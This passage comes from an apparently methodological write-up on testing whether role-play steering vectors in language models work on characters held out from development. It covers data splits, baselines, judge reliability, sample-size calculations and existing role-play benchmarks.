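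The analogy is probably most useful for directions tied to a fixed output, such as answering "yes" or agreeing with the user, since these should be the most sensitive to a change of role. Gilg and colleagues' vector, however, seems to track what the current character wants. The effect of a vector for holding a role firmly would also have to depend on the character, because a nurse and a pirate stay in role by saying different things.

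## What a convincing test on unseen characters requires

The developer has so far tested her vector only on the pirate, the lawyer and the ghost she built it from. To learn whether it works for characters like the nurse, she has to set some characters aside before she extracts anything, and not use them until the vector and its settings are final.

### Three groups of characters

Suppose she can afford 100 characters. The test then has six steps.

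1. List the characters and put close variants together in clusters.
2. Assign each cluster at random to one of three groups, with about 30 characters for extraction, 20 for tuning and 50 for the final test.
3. Extract the vector from the extraction group.
4. Use the tuning group to choose the layer, the coefficient and anything else that is still open, such as the judge's instructions.
5. Write down the settings, the measures and the result that would count as success.
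6. Run the test group once and report the outcome.

Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, 30 extraction characters bring the cosine with the shared part to about 0.94. Twenty tuning characters would probably include at least one role that gets worse under strong steering, if such roles are as common as Song and colleagues found. The test group is the largest because the precision of the final result depends on its size. If the developer changes the coefficient after seeing that result, her 50 test characters become development characters and she needs new ones.

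The clusters matter because a random split can put a surgeon in the extraction group and a nurse in the test group. Success with the nurse might then only show that the vector works for hospital staff. Two characters from the same novel raise the same problem. To find such pairs in a long list, the developer could borrow a technique from *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which compared character profiles using text-embedding models. These models turn a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. *PersonaEval* used the closest matches as wrong answers in a multiple-choice test. The developer would instead use them to build clusters, and should check the result by hand.

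If a nurse character is in the test group, the developer may not use any of the nurse's answers to build a shared direction or a predicted vector. A method that extracts a separate vector for each character does need some of those answers, so the developer extracts the nurse vector from answers to some questions and tests it on other questions, using the layer and coefficient chosen on the tuning group.

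### Near and far characters

A random split produces test characters that mostly resemble the development characters. To test the vector on a new kind of character, the developer has to exclude every character of that kind from extraction and tuning. Her original three characters include a ghost, so another ghost wouldn't count as a new kind.

Occupations similar to those in the extraction group are the easiest test. Nonhuman characters such as dragons and hives test whether the vector depends on the character being human. Results for famous figures depend partly on whether the model recalls specific facts about them, while for invented characters it has only the description. Each kind of character needs its own result, because an overall average would depend on how many of each the developer included.

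In *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory*, Li, Lang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eleven models to play real people and tested them on fictional characters from books, films, theatre and games. They also tested new kinds of users and longer or reworded conversations. Performance tended to fall more as the test data moved further from the training data. A change of user was the greatest risk, so the developer should also vary who is talking to the nurse.

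If a steering method is developed on real people and tested only on fictional characters, the test can't separate the effect of a new character from that of a new kind of character. The developer should hold out some real people as well as all the fictional characters.

### What to compare the steered answers with

If a steered model stays in role as a nurse, a character not used to develop the steering vector, that alone is weak evidence that the vector works on unseen characters. The vector is meant to strengthen a role that a prompt has already assigned, so every condition below uses the same nurse prompt and questions.

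| Comparison | What it checks |
|---|---|
| No steering | Whether the model already played the nurse this well |
| A stronger role prompt | Whether an extra sentence telling the model to stay in role does as much |
| A random vector of equal length | Whether any disturbance of this size has the same effect |
| The pirate's vector at equal length | Whether any role vector would do |
| The nurse's own vector | How much steering can achieve for this character |

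If she wanted a vector to replace the prompt, she would use the model with no role as the baseline and compare the vector mainly with an ordinary nurse prompt. In either case she should draw several random vectors, because their effects can vary a lot.

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues tested in another way whether a vector produces the intended role. They scored each answer by the rules for all six occupations, then subtracted the average gain on the other five from the gain on the intended one. The difference was 24.7 points on Qwen and 9.0 on Llama, but the Llama figure fell to 5.2 when they left out the general professor, whose scoring rules are the easiest to satisfy. Including a vague character can therefore distort this measure.

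The nurse's own vector allows a simple measure of how well a shared direction transfers:

share achieved = (shared vector − no steering) / (own vector − no steering)

If the nurse succeeds on 40% of questions without steering, 52% with the shared vector and 60% with her own, the shared vector adds 12 of the 20 points that her own adds, a share of 60%. The share means little when the character's own vector barely works, because the denominator is close to zero. It can also change with the steering coefficient. With weaker steering, the shared vector might add 4 points and the nurse's own vector 16, for a share of 25%. With stronger steering, both might reach the best score the model can get, for a share of 100%. The developer should therefore report the scores themselves at several coefficients around the one she chose.

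### What to measure

Steering often makes an answer more typical of the character but less coherent, so the main measure should require answers to be both in character and coherent. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues count an answer as a success only if it gets the top role score of 3, scores at least 75 out of 100 for coherence and isn't full of repetition. This definition is sensible but misses smaller changes. On questions outside the role's field, between 61% and 92% of Qwen's answers got a role score of 2, depending on the condition, so the average role score is also worth reporting.

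A model playing a nurse can sound right and still get a dose wrong. The developer needs questions with known answers, including some about things the character should not know. In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) asked models in character whether they knew of something from another era or fictional world, and then asked factual questions about it. Llama-3.1-8B correctly denied knowing of it 94.1% of the time but declined to answer only 37.5% of the factual questions. A steering vector could improve a character's manner without fixing this problem.

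In blind identification, where the judge picks the character from a list, the questions must not reveal the character. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues' judge identified the role 94.4% of the time from answers to questions about the role's own field, whether the role came from a vector or a prompt. With other questions, it was right only 25% to 26% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

A judge can also identify a character because the answer names the role. Llama often stated its role when prompted, but never when steered. On questions outside the role's field, prompting led steering by 31.6 points in blind identification, but by only 10.3 points when neither answer named the role. The developer should remove statements of the role before judging and include similar characters on the list, such as a doctor and a care worker when the character is the nurse.

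The researcher should also report the share of characters that steering makes worse, because the average gain doesn't show it. For example, if the average gain is 10 points and individual gains are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 points, steering makes about 31% of characters worse.

### How far to trust the judge

Language models do most of the scoring in this field, and they are not always good at telling characters apart. Zhou and colleagues gave models and people short exchanges from novels, scripts and videos and asked who was speaking, usually with four options. The best model was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people. The test was deliberately hard, because the researchers dropped every case where one strong model was more than 50% confident in the right answer. The models date from 2025, so current ones probably do better. Models that reasoned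 before answering did best, while further training on role-play data didn't help and sometimes hurt.

Some judging errors only shrink the measured effect of steering. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of the answers that are in role and 20% of those that aren't. If steering raises the true share of in-role answers from 30% to 50%, the measured share rises from 41% to 55%, a gain of 14 points instead of 20.

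Errors that depend on the steering are more dangerous. If the vector adds stock phrases about patients and wards, the judge might start accepting 35% of the answers that aren't in role. The measured share would then rise from 41% to about 52% even if the true share had stayed at 30%. Tuning makes this more likely because it favours settings that the judge scores highly. The developer should therefore use a different judge for the final test, preferably one from a different company than the steered model.

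Human ratings are needed to check whether the judge's errors depend on the condition. Wu and colleagues compared three judges with human ratings of role-play. The average correlation was 0.50 for the worst judge and 0.63 for the best, GPT-4.1, whose scores therefore shared only about 40% of their variance with the human ratings.

One of the researchers in Sampedro Mazon and colleagues' human check read 50 pairs of answers on the borderline between the top two scores. Where this rater had a preference, it matched the judge's on 77.6% of pairs, with a 95% interval from 63% to 88%. About 270 such pairs would narrow the interval to roughly ±5 points. The developer would want at least two raters who don't know which answers are steered. The sample should include every kind of character and every condition, since a judge that is reliable for lawyers may not be reliable for an invented character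 described only in a profile.

### How many characters

The claim concerns new characters, so the character is the unit that counts. The developer first averages the gain over all of a character's questions, which leaves one number per character. The 95% interval for the mean of N such numbers extends

t · s / √N

on either side, where s is the standard deviation between characters and t is a factor that falls from 2.57 with six characters to about 2 with 50. The table assumes that s is 20 points.

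| Test characters | 95% interval for the average gain | Highest plausible failure rate if none fails |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | ±21 points | 39% |
| 10 | ±14 points | 26% |
| 20 | ±9 points | 14% |
| 50 | ±6 points | 6% |
| 100 | ±4 points | 3% |

The last column instead concerns the share of all characters on which the method fails. If that share is p, the chance that none of 10 randomly chosen characters fails is (1 − p)¹⁰. This chance drops to 5% when p is 26%, so ten successes in a row are still compatible with a method that fails on a quarter of characters. To lower that limit from 26% to 1%, the developer would need about 300 randomly chosen characters without a failure.

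Asking each character more questions hardly narrows the interval for the average gain. Suppose a character's gain also varies from question to question, with a standard deviation of 50 points. Testing ten characters on 100 questions each gives an interval of ±14.7 points, and an unlimited number of questions would only reduce it to ±14.3. Testing fifty characters on 20 questions each requires the same 1,000 pairs of answers but reduces the interval to ±6.5 points.

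The number of questions per character matters more when counting the characters that get worse. If the average gain is 10 points and the true standard deviation between characters is 5, about 2% of characters really get worse. With 25 questions per character, noise would make about 19% appear to get worse. If every character answers the same questions, the result also depends on that set, so the developer should check that it holds on other questions.

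A spread of 20 points is realistic for roles. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues' gains from the role-specific part of their vectors imply a standard deviation of 17 to 21 points across their six roles. An interval based on roles would extend at least 17 points either way, which is more than the average gain, so it would include zero. The study's intervals are based on questions instead and are much narrower, at about ±4 points for the whole vector. Intervals based on questions are the right choice for testing whether steering works on these six roles, but they provide little evidence about whether it works on others.

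Six characters can be enough if the effect is large and similar across characters, as it was in Gilg and colleagues' steering test. The average effect there was 90 points, and the same calculation gives an interval of ±5 to ±8 points around it. But that interval applies only to characters chosen in the same way, and the personas in that test all had prompts that stated their tastes.

### Role-play benchmarks that hold characters out

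Researchers who fine-tune models for role-play have separated seen from unseen characters since at least 2023. Several of their benchmarks could supply test characters for steering, although they weren't designed for it.

RoleBench, from *RoleLLM* (2023), has one split by instruction and another by role. The role split uses 80 English-speaking characters for training and 10 for testing. *RoleMRC* (2025) reports 7,500 test items for new roles and 32,800 for new instructions. Even with 7,500 items, testing on only ten characters would give an interval of about ±14 points under the assumptions above. A steering study could divide the 90 characters differently, for example into 30 for extraction, 20 for tuning and 40 for testing.

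Another option is to develop the method on one benchmark and test it on others. In *Thinking in Character*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on RoleBench's characters and tested it on two other collections, one with 500 character profiles and one with 3,956 characters. Both are large enough to give precise results for each kind of character. All three collections draw at least partly on well-known fiction, so the developer would have to check for characters that appear in more than one.

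Holding out whole books or films avoids splitting related characters between training and test. *EvolvingWorld* (Zong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has language models simulate how a story continues from a given point. It draws on 57 books, and some of its 222 test cases come from books absent from training. Each simulation can run for 20 scenes with 50 interactions each, which would make it useful for testing whether a steered character lasts. Choosing a steering coefficient this way would take a lot of compute, though, and a bad score could come from the simulated world rather than from the character. The main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also gave its two highest character scores to Claude Opus 4.6 and itself. Both may deserve them, but this is a reason to add a judge from another company.

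*Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) excludes the test films and their characters from training. Its method scored 72.7 on the held-out films, compared with 69.4 for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The researchers limit their claim to new films and characters within cinematic role-play. The same split would also work for testing steering, but the test questions depend on video, which most steered models can't process.

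Three other benchmarks have no held-out group but cover a useful range of characters. One, by Han and colleagues, has 40 characters from five cultural regions, with equal numbers of real and fictional characters and of historical and contemporary ones in each region. Its questions are multiple-choice, so scoring doesn't need an LLM judge, but they don't measure how a character talks.

*RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) has a much larger pool of 7,957 role profiles in eight categories, including 1,064 in care and service, where a nurse would belong. Each role faces dilemmas in which its values conflict with the model's usual ethics, and the score is the share of decisions that favour the role. This tests how a character acts as well as how it sounds. Models' decisions favoured the role more often for caring and family roles than for technical and official ones, so a random sample should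 be balanced by category. GPT-4o wrote the full profiles from one-sentence descriptions, so they may be more alike than profiles written by many different people.

Wu and colleagues' ten invented characters are too few to support a separate result, but their software can build test conversations for any character a developer writes.

She could combine occupations from Lai and colleagues, famous and fictional figures from Han and colleagues, and new characters of her own. Fifty test characters split evenly among these four kinds would give an interval of about ±13 points for each kind. Narrowing each interval to ±6 would need about 200 characters in total.

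### What the main steering studies held out

None of the studies below used separate groups of characters for extraction, tuning and testing, though Gilg and colleagues came close. In tests of a method, each character has its own vector by design, so researchers can develop only the settings on other characters. "Neither" means the researchers held out neither characters nor questions.

| Study and test | Claim tested | Finding the vector | Choosing the settings |
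|---|---|---|---|
| Gilg and colleagues, six personas | Direction | Held-out characters | Held-out characters, but coefficient range set after seeing the Assistant's results |
| Lu and colleagues, capping with harmful personas | Direction | Held-out characters | Neither |
| Tang, Wan and colleagues, 26 characters | Direction | Held-out characters | Separate characters not stated |
| Jeong and colleagues, simulated students | Direction | Held-out characters | Results given for several strengths |
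| *The Granularity Axis*, steering | Direction | No characters in the test | No characters in the test |
| Sampedro Mazon and colleagues, six occupations | Method | Own vector | Held-out questions only |
| Potertì and colleagues, 29 roles | Method | Own vector | Held-out questions only |
| Song and colleagues, 275 roles | Method | Own vector | Each role's own scores |
| Bas and Novak, 50 targets | Method | Own vector | Coefficients compared on the same targets |
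| Heyman and Vandeputte, three traits | Method | Own vector | Held-out traits, but coefficient set for each test trait |
| Feng and colleagues, written personas | Prediction from traits | Held-out characters | Neither |
| Sun and colleagues, 500 new descriptions | Prediction from text | Held-out concepts, not characters | Layer 20 for all descriptions |
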